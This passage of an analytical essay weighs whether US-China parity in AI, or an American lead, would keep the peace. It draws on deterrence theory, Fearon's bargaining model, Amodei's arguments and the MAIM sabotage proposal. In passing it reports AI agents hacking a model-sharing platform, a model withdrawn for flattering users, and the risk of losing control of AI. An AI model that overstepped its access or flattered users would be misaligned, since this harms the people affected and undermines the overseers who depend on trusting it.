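A government that doubts its submarines and launchers would survive an attack will be tempted to rely on launching its missiles on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive, which is cheaper than building new missiles. Pimpale writes that fear of an American first strike was reportedly one reason China moved towards launch on warning, and that shorter attack times could put its system on more of a hair trigger. Governments could also give more commanders the authority to launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling them, as Goldstein and Salib suggest. Such measures would make a disarming strike harder, but they would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A government that feared an AI-assisted first strike would have less time to check a false alarm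 like those of 1979 and 1983, and less confidence that waiting was safe.

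## The case that matched AI forces would keep the peace

Most of the dangers above arise when one side pulls ahead. Some analysts conclude that the United States has less to fear from China catching up in AI than most people in Washington assume. Chinese officials have long argued that no country should dominate the technology.

### Mallaby on the nuclear monopoly

Sebastian Mallaby compares AI to nuclear weapons in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. The only country to drop atomic bombs did so when no other country had them. Once others had the bomb, using it became very risky, and nobody did. Mallaby thinks parity prevented a superpower war, so somewhat stronger Chinese AI "might be even a stabilizing thing".

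However, American nuclear restraint began well before the Soviet Union reached parity. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki at the end of a world war it was already winning. It kept its monopoly for four more years, through the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, without using another bomb. It also used none in Korea, when the Soviet Union had only a few bombs and no good way to deliver them to American cities. China also already has nuclear weapons, so better AI would have to add to the protection they give. It might help China hide its nuclear forces from an American AI, or discourage wars that both sides expect to keep non-nuclear.

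Mallaby is "very happy for American power to be higher than Chinese power" and doesn't treat parity as a goal. Mallaby worries more that criminals and terrorists will get hold of powerful models, because Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and are only about eight months behind. Mallaby would relax some American limits on chip exports in return for China's help in stopping dangerous models from spreading. Mallaby also doubts that the first country to build a very powerful model wins the race, because armies and companies take a long time to put models to use. If that is right, an eight-month lead in the laboratory gives a much smaller lead in usable military force, and rough parity could survive a breakthrough on one side.

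### Kreps on the years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection that also contains Fearon's chapter, worries less about which side is ahead than about whether each side can tell. Her argument starts from the security dilemma, described by the political scientist Robert Jervis. When a country arms to protect itself, its rivals often can't tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. AI makes this problem harder because much of the progress is in data, code and private computing clusters rather than in missiles that rivals can count.

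Kreps therefore thinks the most dangerous time is the run-up to AGI, when everyone expects a transformative technology and nobody knows how close the rival is. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly deeply uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962, when they went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. It would be safer to get through the run-up to AGI quickly, as long as each government could follow the other's progress. In the arrangement Kreps has in mind, governments and companies would publish test results and reveal roughly how much computing power they use, but could keep their code and training data secret.

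Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. A government considering a blockade could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and where the crisis might lead. If both governments' systems produced similar forecasts, diplomats would have a common starting point.

Kreps considers several objections. Both governments could trust systems that share the same mistake. A country that disclosed its progress could lose out to one that hid it, and China might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage. In response, Kreps proposes disclosing progress in small steps that the other side can check, and testing the systems early so that militaries have procedures ready for when the systems fail.

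But openness calms a rival only if the information is good news for it. If American companies published results showing that they were two years ahead and accelerating, China would be less uncertain and more frightened. Kreps's argument for speed and visibility is therefore much stronger if the two sides are also close to parity.

Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On Brundage's timetable, the ambiguous period would be short, but governments would have little time to agree on what to disclose. He also thinks speed is dangerous because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety.

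### China's argument against dominance

The Chinese government's account of nuclear history is much like Mallaby's, but from the side that lacked the bomb. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, says that China had to develop nuclear weapons to "break the existing nuclear monopoly, and prevent nuclear wars". American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s. The office accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", and lists a shift towards "greater equilibrium" in global power as a hopeful trend. It also says that military AI should support strategic stability, and that China will not join an AI arms race, although it will keep modernising its forces in line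 with global military trends.

President Xi Jinping made a similar case at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to DW. Fortune (2026) reported that he also urged countries to oppose "placing one's own security above that of other countries" in AI. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, was blunter in September. *AI becomes the new arms race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported him saying that China would never let any country "achieve AI dominance". Gao said China could prevent this by releasing open-source models, and that its control of rare earths could also limit how much AI the United States turns into weapons.

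These statements reject American dominance, but they don't commit China to stopping at parity. A country that is behind has an obvious reason to praise balance, and Gao also said China would keep strengthening its own position. Some Chinese commentators treat the race as one China has to win. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reports an academic's warning that a decline in China's power could shift its leverage over Taiwan. For decades China settled for a nuclear force far smaller than the American one, which is some evidence that it can accept less than superiority, though the recent expansion of its arsenal weakens that evidence.

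The Chinese position also conflicts with Kreps's on openness. The State Council Information Office argues that, in present conditions, it is most useful for countries to be open about their intentions and policies, and cites China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. A commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) traces this to an arms control tradition that values military modernisation and "a high level of secrecy" over reassuring rivals. An American planner would learn little about the quality of China's targeting software from a statement of peaceful intent.

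### Why attackers may be easier to hit

AI parity can prevent a conventional war only if it makes attacking less attractive. Fearon guesses that it would, because AI makes targets easier to find and hit, and attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground. Attackers could use the same AI to aim at the defenders, but Fearon sees no reason why this would help them more than it helps defenders shooting at moving troops. AI could also give defenders more sophisticated, remotely controlled mines.

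Two recent wars that Fearon mentions suggest that drones help the attacker when only one side has good ones, and mostly help the defender when both sides do. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, whose older air defences could do little to stop them. Azerbaijan won in 44 days. In Ukraine both armies had large numbers of drones, and after 2022 the front moved slowly even when one side was willing to lose many soldiers for a few villages.

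Two wars can't settle the question, especially as minefields and artillery also slowed both armies in Ukraine. Attackers could still succeed where the defence was thin. Ukraine broke through weakly held Russian lines near Kharkiv in 2022 and crossed into Russia's Kursk region in 2024, despite the drones overhead. The bigger problem for the parity argument is that a defensive advantage prevents a war only if the would-be attacker believes in it beforehand. Russia's leaders expected a quick victory and found out how strong the defence was only after they had invaded.

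A Chinese force invading Taiwan would be unusually exposed, because it would have to cross open water and land on defended beaches. But China could instead bombard or blockade the island without landing anyone, and American ships coming to help would then have to cross open water within range of Chinese missiles. Better surveillance would hurt whichever side had to move, which might be the side defending the status quo.

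### Doubts about hacked systems

Fearon also suggests that AI could make war less attractive by helping both sides break into each other's military networks. A commander who suspects that the enemy is inside the network can't be sure that the radars, radios and missiles will work in a war. When something fails in an exercise, it may be an ordinary fault or a sign of sabotage. If both sides are about equally exposed, Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace", because starting any complicated operation would become riskier.

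Fear of hacking might restrain attackers more than defenders, because an attack usually has more steps that can fail. If a landing involves 50 steps that all have to work, each with an independent 99% chance of success, the whole plan has a 61% chance. If fear of hacking lowers the commander's confidence in each step to 97%, the commander's estimate for the whole plan falls to 22%. For a simpler defence with ten such steps, the estimate falls from 90% to 74%.

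But the same doubts can push leaders to act early. A government that thinks its missiles could be switched off may prefer to fire them while they still work. An intruder has a similar incentive, because the defenders could find and close its secret way into their network at any time. In the crisis model, hacking increases both the harm from waiting and the risk of attacking.

The effect also depends on parity. Fearon warns that a side able to remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's would be much more dangerous, at least for a while. An eight-month lead in AI might briefly matter a lot in cyber warfare, even if it matters little for missile production, because new software can spread through a network in days, whereas a new missile takes years to build.

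There is little evidence from real wars that fear of hacking has kept anyone from attacking. Russia opened its 2022 invasion with a cyberattack that knocked out thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's forces relied on. The Ukrainians switched to other channels and kept fighting. This suggests that armies can work around a successful hack, which gives an attacker less reason to fear one.

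### A second strike without nuclear weapons

The most developed proposal, Lim and Fearon's *The Conventional Balance of Terror* (2025), concerns missiles with conventional warheads. It applies Wohlstetter's and Schelling's reasoning about nuclear forces to the western Pacific. It cites Pentagon estimates that China had about 20 medium-range ballistic missiles in 2005 and 1,300 in 2024. Almost all of China's ballistic missiles, except the intercontinental ones, can carry conventional warheads. Many American forces in the region are surface ships or depend on fixed bases, and China could hit both in the first hours of a war.

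American planners have considered striking first in response. Admiral Samuel Paparo told a Senate committee in 2024 that the United States needed to be able to "blind" Chinese forces, meaning disable the sensors and networks that guide their missiles. Lim and Fearon doubt that this would work against so many mobile missiles and thousands of underground facilities, and they think it would make a crisis more dangerous. If China expected a blinding attack, it would have a strong reason to shoot first. If the attack damaged China's nuclear warning or command systems, China might conclude that its nuclear forces were next.

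Their alternative is a "conventional triad" of submarines, long-range bombers and truck-mounted launchers, all armed with long-range missiles and connected by a network that can survive attack. Enough of these forces would survive a Chinese first strike to hit back. Longer range makes launchers easier to hide, because doubling the range roughly quadruples the area they could be in. Firing missiles is also usually cheaper than intercepting them, so survivable launchers are a better investment than more defences for ships and bases.

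China already has much of what Lim and Fearon want the United States to build, at least on land. Its submarines are a weak point. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the nuclear-armed ones as far noisier than their American and Russian counterparts. The two countries could therefore have equally secure forces of very different kinds. The American force would take a long time to build. Lim and Fearon expect 100 or more new B-21 bombers to take a decade or longer, and American shipyards are struggling to build submarines faster.

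AI could make these forces, like nuclear launchers, easier to find. Fearon thinks the hiding side would have good countermeasures, especially if it had time to adapt or had similar AI of its own. Parity would help because a government that understood what its rival's AI could detect would be better able to fool it. A government far behind might not know that its hiding places no longer worked.

Mobile launchers have survived fairly well in recent wars. Russia had great difficulty destroying Ukraine's HIMARS, truck-mounted rocket launchers that fire and drive away within minutes. Iran's launchers fared worse in June 2025, when Israeli aircraft flew almost freely over the west of the country. Israeli officials said they had destroyed about half or more of Iran's missile launchers, but Iran was still firing on the last day of the 12-day war. Neither the United States nor China could expect to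 fly so freely over the other. Parked bombers are less safe, as Ukraine showed the same month by attacking them with drones smuggled into Russia.

### Whether conventional losses are frightening enough

The same war between Israel and Iran illustrates the main objection to a conventional balance of terror. Iran had a working second-strike force, which fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed about 30 people. Israeli leaders had expected retaliation and attacked anyway, because they thought an Iranian nuclear bomb would be worse. Russia has likewise kept fighting in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of casualties. Like nuclear missiles, conventional missiles can hit a country's cities before its army is defeated, but they do too little damage to make victory pointless.

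In the crisis model, the scale of the damage matters even if striking first gives no more of an advantage than it does in a nuclear war. Suppose a nuclear war does 90 units of damage to a country that strikes first and 100 to one that is struck first, while a conventional war does 9 or 10. With nothing else at stake, striking first is the better choice in either war only if the chance of being attacked exceeds 0.9. Now suppose the leader also expects to lose something worth 8 if peace continues, such as any hope of bringing Taiwan under Beijing's control. By Ellsberg's formula, the nuclear threshold barely changes, to 0.89, but the conventional threshold drops to 0.5. If the expected loss is 9, the conventional threshold drops to zero, and the leader has a reason to attack even without fearing an attack.

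A conventional second strike therefore has to deter mainly by making the attack fail, rather than through what Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, calls deterrence by punishment. If surviving American missiles sank an invasion fleet, China would be denied what it was fighting for. Firing them at factories on the mainland would only punish China, and might not hurt enough to deter it.

American leaders would face a similar calculation. In a 2023 war game that Lim and Fearon describe, the United States lost two of its 11 aircraft carriers and up to 20 of its about 80 cruisers and destroyers. Losses on that scale would weaken the country for years, but it would survive them. Fear that a conventional war would turn nuclear might also restrain both governments, but much of the restraint would then come from nuclear weapons, with or without AI parity.

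### How many of the six conditions are met

Of the six conditions for nuclear stability, matched AI forces would best meet the one requiring that each side's ability to retaliate survive an attack. China's mobile missiles largely meet it already, and American forces could in the 2030s if the United States built what Lim and Fearon propose. Survivable missiles would also give leaders more time to decide, because a government that could still hit back after an attack would not have to act on the first alarming report. The attacker would be easy to identify after a missile salvo or an invasion, but much harder to identify after a cyber attack.

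The case is weaker on whether rivals can count each other's forces and whether those forces change slowly, because an army could install better targeting software overnight without its rival noticing. Below the nuclear level, the condition that damage be certain and unbearable isn't met at all. AI parity might convince a government that an attack would probably fail, but the government could still decide to try if it cared enough about what it might gain.

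## The case that matched AI forces would be unstable

The argument for parity assumes that two governments with similar AI would both decide that attacking isn't worth the risk. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has questioned this, arguing that evenly matched rivals would have no reason to slow down and that each might expect to win a war. Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead by keeping advanced chips out of China, a policy that would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But several academics who reject this policy agree with much of his reasoning about parity.

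### Why equal rivals keep going

In early 2025 Amodei told Jordan Schneider, of the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, that if the United States and China were "neck and neck at every stage", both would keep developing AI because it has so much economic and military value. Nobody can bind two rival states the way Congress can bind all American companies with one law. Amodei guessed that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer. He thought the two governments would stop only if they saw very strong evidence that AI threatened every country, and he did not think such evidence existed yet.

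The Pentagon's calculations in the 1960s showed diminishing returns from adding warheads to a retaliatory force, which gave nuclear planners a reason to stop. A government whose AI can find most of a rival's missile launchers has no such reason, because a better model might find the rest. Amodei expects models to keep getting smarter, though he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the practical value of extra intelligence might eventually level off. The race could then calm down, but nobody knows when that would happen.

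*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then tries to refute it. Its numbers only rank the outcomes for one country from better to worse.

| Outcome for one country | Case for racing | After their revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |
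| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the middle column, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a two-sided race because it makes war and loss of control over AI more likely, and the value of racing alone because the winner might not gain lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is generally in nobody's interest, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

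But even with the revised numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a nervous government would still race. The revisions matter because they make the temptation small. Any penalty for racing, such as sanctions, would make holding back the better choice for a government that trusted its rival to do the same. That trust would require a way to check what the rival was doing.

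### Corners cut under competition

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition is already making AI developers careless. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others relax theirs. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing explains some of this speed, but if it explained all of it, fewer known faults would have reached the public. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users.

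Brundage expects armies to go the same way. He thinks slow procurement and a preference for human control will delay them, but that they will come to find it intolerable to be more cautious than the enemy. Haste could also make commanders too confident in a targeting program that was not fully tested.

His examples come from competing companies, mostly within the United States, at a time when the United States was ahead of China. They are good evidence that competition reduces caution, but they don't show that parity between countries was the cause. They also suggest that a national lead won't add much caution if the leading country's companies are racing each other.

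### When both sides expect to win

Amodei made another argument in the interview with Patel: deterrence keeps the nuclear balance stable, but uncertainty about whose AI would win a fight could make an AI balance unstable. Each side might put its chance of winning at 90%. "They can't both be right, but they can both think that," he said. He raised this as a possibility rather than a forecast, along with another in which AI favours attackers so strongly that either side could easily destroy everything.

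Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how both sides could make this mistake. Unlike planes or missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the enemy had already broken into its networks.

Fearon developed the standard way of analysing this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), though his recent work is more hopeful about parity. He asked why governments fight when war always destroys something they could have divided. Suppose two people can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20 cost), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better than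 a fight.

More generally, if the stake is worth 1, country A wins with probability p, and war inflicts losses of c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> on the two countries, then war is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. These values add up to less than 1, so some peaceful division of the stake is better for both.

The result changes if the two countries disagree about who would win. Let A put its own chance at p<sub>A</sub> and B put its own chance at p<sub>B</sub>. A will accept no less than p<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>, and B no less than p<sub>B</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>. No division satisfies both if

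p<sub>A</sub> + p<sub>B</sub> > 1 + c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

If both people in the $100 example think they have a 90% chance of winning, each expects $70 from fighting, and they can't both get $70 out of $100. The cost of fighting would have to double to $40 each before an even split was as good as a fight. In Amodei's case, the two countries can avoid war only if the combined costs of war reach 80% of the value of the stake. These costs are relative to what each government hopes to gain, so the same losses count for less when a government values the stake more.

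### Whether rational governments would make this mistake

Fearon did not think that optimism alone could explain a war between rational governments. There is only one true probability that A will win, so if the two estimates add up to 180%, at least one side must be wrong, and both should realise that a better deal exists. They could try to find it by comparing what they know, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply take the other's word. With AI, proving strength can also reduce it. If a government showed that it had found a way into its rival's air defence network, the rival would close it.

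The political scientists Mark Fey and Kris Ramsay went further in 2007, arguing that mutual optimism cannot lead rational governments to war. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that this result comes from the unrealistic assumption that one side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In the more usual model they defend, a country content with the current division makes a single offer to a challenger, which either accepts it or goes to war.

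Suppose the challenger's military AI is either strong, giving it an 80% chance of winning a war, or weak, giving it 40%. The challenger knows which, but the defender doesn't. If each side would lose 0.1 of the stake by fighting, a strong challenger will accept a deal that gives it at least 0.7 of the stake, and a weak one will accept at least 0.3. Offering 0.7 guarantees peace. Offering 0.3 leaves the defender with 0.4 more if the challenger is weak, but leads to war if it is strong, which leaves the defender with an expected 0.1 instead of 0.3. The low offer is worth the risk unless the defender thinks the chance of facing a strong challenger is more than two-thirds.

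War can therefore break out between governments that are much less confident than the ones Amodei describes. A defender that thought the challenger was 60% likely to be strong would give itself only a 36% chance of winning but would still make the low offer.

If the defender's spies could narrow the challenger's chance of winning to either 55% or 65%, the low offer would be worth making only if a strong challenger was less than one-third likely. AI that outsiders can't assess widens the range again and makes the gamble more attractive, so Amodei's worry holds up even if both governments are rational.

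### Limited wars under a nuclear threat

If two governments are both certain they would win a war, their estimated probabilities of victory add up to 2, the highest possible total. By Fearon's inequality, even then a peaceful deal that both prefer to war exists if their combined losses from fighting would exceed the value of what is at stake. A nuclear exchange would do many times more damage than anything the United States and China might fight over is worth. Mutual optimism is therefore mainly a danger in wars that both sides expect to keep limited.

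Suppose drones and missiles did most of the fighting, and each side's losses in a war equaled only 0.1 times the stake. If both sides put their chances of winning above 60%, no deal would be acceptable to both. A 1% risk of nuclear war, with losses to each side of 100 times the stake, would raise their combined expected losses from 0.2 to 2.2 times the stake, and a deal would always be possible. With a 0.1% risk, the combined expected losses would be only 0.4 times the stake, and no deal would be possible if both sides put their chances above 70%.

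So peace could depend on whether leaders think the nuclear risk is 1% or 0.1%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. Leaders who trust their AI to win a war may also trust it to keep the war limited. They might also underestimate the war's other harms. Drones have done much of the fighting in Ukraine, but both armies have suffered enormous casualties.

The danger comes from disagreement about the balance, whether or not the two sides are equal. Suppose the United States had an 80% chance of winning a war and both governments knew it. Their estimates of their own chances would add up to 100%, and they could make a deal. If China instead put its own chance at 50%, the estimates would add up to 130%, and there would be no deal if the combined costs of war were below 30% of the value of what was at stake. Forces that both governments knew to be equal would be safer than a large American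 lead that China didn't believe in.

Patel objected that Amodei's reasoning would count against letting AI spread anywhere. Amodei replied that he expected AI to spread eventually. He then raised another concern, that governments would use it to oppress their own people.

### The case for a lasting lead

Amodei wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, partly so that they have time to be careful. In the conversation with Schneider, he imagined a two-year lead that would let American developers spend six months making sure their systems were safe. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in a June 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote. The United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for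 safety work, and American negotiators could then use their strong position to set up an international safety regime.

A country can build a lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up leaves less time for caution, so Amodei prefers export controls on chips and on the machines that make them. He accepts that smugglers can get tens of thousands of chips into China, but a million would cost close to $100 billion, and smuggling on that scale is much harder to hide. He also accepts that China will probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he expects the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest.

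Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), adds that an early lead may grow by itself, because each generation of AI helps to design the next. He thinks defences against hostile drones, hacking and propaganda will work only if the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's. He also doesn't want to rely on nuclear deterrence, because a country with far better AI might manipulate the people who operate its rival's nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over another country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei isn't sure that any of this is possible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to risk relying on deterrence.

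Apart from the risk of war, he argues that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could defeat the others, each could use it to repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves. He told Patel that he wants democracies to negotiate the rules for AI from a stronger position, though he doesn't want them simply to take charge. He also warns that democratic governments could turn AI against their own citizens.

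### How China might see the lead

A lead can reassure the country that has it and frighten its rival. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei on the Effective Altruism Forum, says his essay never mentions the security dilemma and argues that his hostility to China makes an arms race more likely. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi supports export controls but thinks such an adversarial approach is unlikely to end well.

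Amodei hopes that the leading side would show restraint, but China would have to believe that it would. An American president could promise not to use a decisive advantage, but no court could enforce the promise, and a later president could break it. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 theory to this situation and treats such commitment problems as a greater danger than secrecy about each side's strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence.

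By Fearon's reasoning, a US lead prevents mutual optimism only if China recognises it. But if China recognises the lead and expects it to grow, Chinese leaders have more reason to fear the future.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American sprint meant to beat China could cause it to start racing. But China's public behaviour is weak evidence, because a government that was racing might well hide it. American policy is no clearer a guide to intentions. The US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and now allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Amodei told Patel that such sales go ahead "because there's so much money riding on it". A strategy that needs years of strict controls has to withstand that commercial pressure.

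### Theft and the size of the lead

China could also steal much of an American lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, where a company at level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put the leading AI companies at level two or three and don't expect a quick improvement. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished model without paying to develop it. A competitor can also train its own model on a better model's answers to ordinary customers, a method called distillation.

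Theft undermines a lead in models more than a lead in chips. Brundage expects other states to be not far behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run AI systems. A stolen model is much less useful to an army that can run only a few copies. This is a good argument for export controls, even if American companies can't keep their secrets.

But Amodei's plan needs a longer lead than the United States seems to have. Pimpale and Mallaby put the gap between American and Chinese models at about seven or eight months. If American companies spent six of those months on safety, they would have one or two left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance could require being many generations ahead of a rival, not just one. If so, a lead of a few months could alarm China without giving the United States much power over it.

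### What racing does to safety

Faster development leaves less time to learn how to control each generation of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each new model, or to use it in their safety work, before a more capable one replaced it. Tests for dangerous abilities would also be much less useful, because a developer that can't risk stopping is unlikely to act on the results.

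Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow their work too. This is a fair point about technical research, but it doesn't apply to passing laws or negotiating with China, which AI can't speed up nearly as much.

Amodei could answer that chip controls widen the gap without making American companies go faster. But those companies would still have to spend the extra time on safety, and Brundage's examples suggest that they wouldn't do so voluntarily. Amodei would rely on the US government to make them. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do this, since it speaks of "global AI dominance" and has cited the risk of losing ground as a reason not to regulate. The evidence of danger has grown since Amodei spoke to Schneider. Rendall and colleagues cite an investigation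 into how AI agents behaved when OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026.

Sharing methods for keeping AI under control would help whether the United States was ahead of China or level with it. Rendall and colleagues want countries to do this, since no government gains if its rival loses control of its AI systems. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Amodei wants to stay ahead of China, but he told Schneider that he would be happy for the Chinese company DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

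## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Amodei's plan for a lasting lead assumes that China would leave American data centres alone while the lead grew. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (who then ran the data company Scale AI), argues that no great power would hold back in this way. It proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a balance in which every country expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them through AI. If the threat worked, neither the United States nor China could safely pull far ahead, so the two would stay close to parity.

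### How the proposal works

The main fear is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A small lead could then become huge. Suppose the United States was seven months ahead when a recursion made its research ten times faster. By the time China began its own recursion, the Americans would have made almost six years of progress at the old pace. They might use that progress to develop weapons that could overcome nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, points out that China would be in danger even if the Americans meant no harm, because they might lose control of what they had built.

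A worried government would start by spying on its rival's laboratories, as intelligence agencies already do. It could then turn to covert sabotage, such as tampering that spoils a training run, and after that to open cyberattacks and to missile strikes on data centres or their power supplies. As a last resort, it could attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are easy to hit. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

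Several other measures are meant to keep this deterrence stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They would also allow inspections, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Finally, they would leave their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation.

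### A prediction and a recommendation

The paper predicts that sabotage, or the fear of it, will stop any country from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone. It also recommends that governments strengthen the threat, because it considers slow development by both countries the safest path available. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates these two claims. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is wrong, since sabotage might be both likely and disastrous.

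*Superintelligence Strategy* treats MAIM as the existing state of affairs. MAIM's proponents were more cautious in a TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that they expected it to "become the default regime" as governments recognised the danger. The cautious version fits events better so far. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), sees little sign that either government is thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

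Countries attack data centres in wartime. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third commercial data centre was hit in Bahrain, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). But Iran was retaliating for US and Israeli bombing that had begun the day before, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

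Earlier sabotage of nuclear programmes is closer to what the paper describes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's work on nuclear weapons, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that governments will sabotage a technology they fear, although North Korea still got nuclear weapons. However, none of the three targets could have reliably answered with a nuclear strike on the saboteur's homeland, as China and the United States could.

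### How MAIM differs from MAD

MAIM was deliberately named after mutual assured destruction (MAD). *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) lists features that made MAD effective and argues that MAIM lacks most of them. The table draws on that comparison.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence |
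| How visible the trigger is | Radars and satellites can detect missiles in flight | Much of the progress is in software and hard to see |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's cities | Delays or ends the rival's AI project |
| How reliable the response is | Close to certain if enough weapons survive | Unproven |
| Whether the target knows who responded | Almost always | Yes after a missile strike, often not after a cyberattack |
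| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI data centres |

The biggest difference is that MAD is stable when neither side can gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM works only if each side can attack first and succeed. Mazarr therefore argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War balance. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two work differently. They describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strictly speaking, an attack under MAIM would be preventive, because the attacker fears a worse balance of power later rather than an imminent strike.

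Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage. A government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever is to blame. This is true when sabotage is only meant to obstruct a project, but they also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. If engineers in Virginia find a corrupted training run and can't tell whether China, Russia or a software bug caused it, they have lost some work without receiving a warning.

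MAIM has something like a secure second strike. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, notes that sabotaging a country's AI project generally doesn't stop it from sabotaging yours. China couldn't win the race just by wrecking American data centres, because the United States would still have the hackers and missiles to wreck China's. But losing some data centres is far more bearable than losing a country's largest cities, so the fear of retaliation in kind is a much weaker restraint. The defender accepts that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

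### Whether China would act and the United States would back down

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

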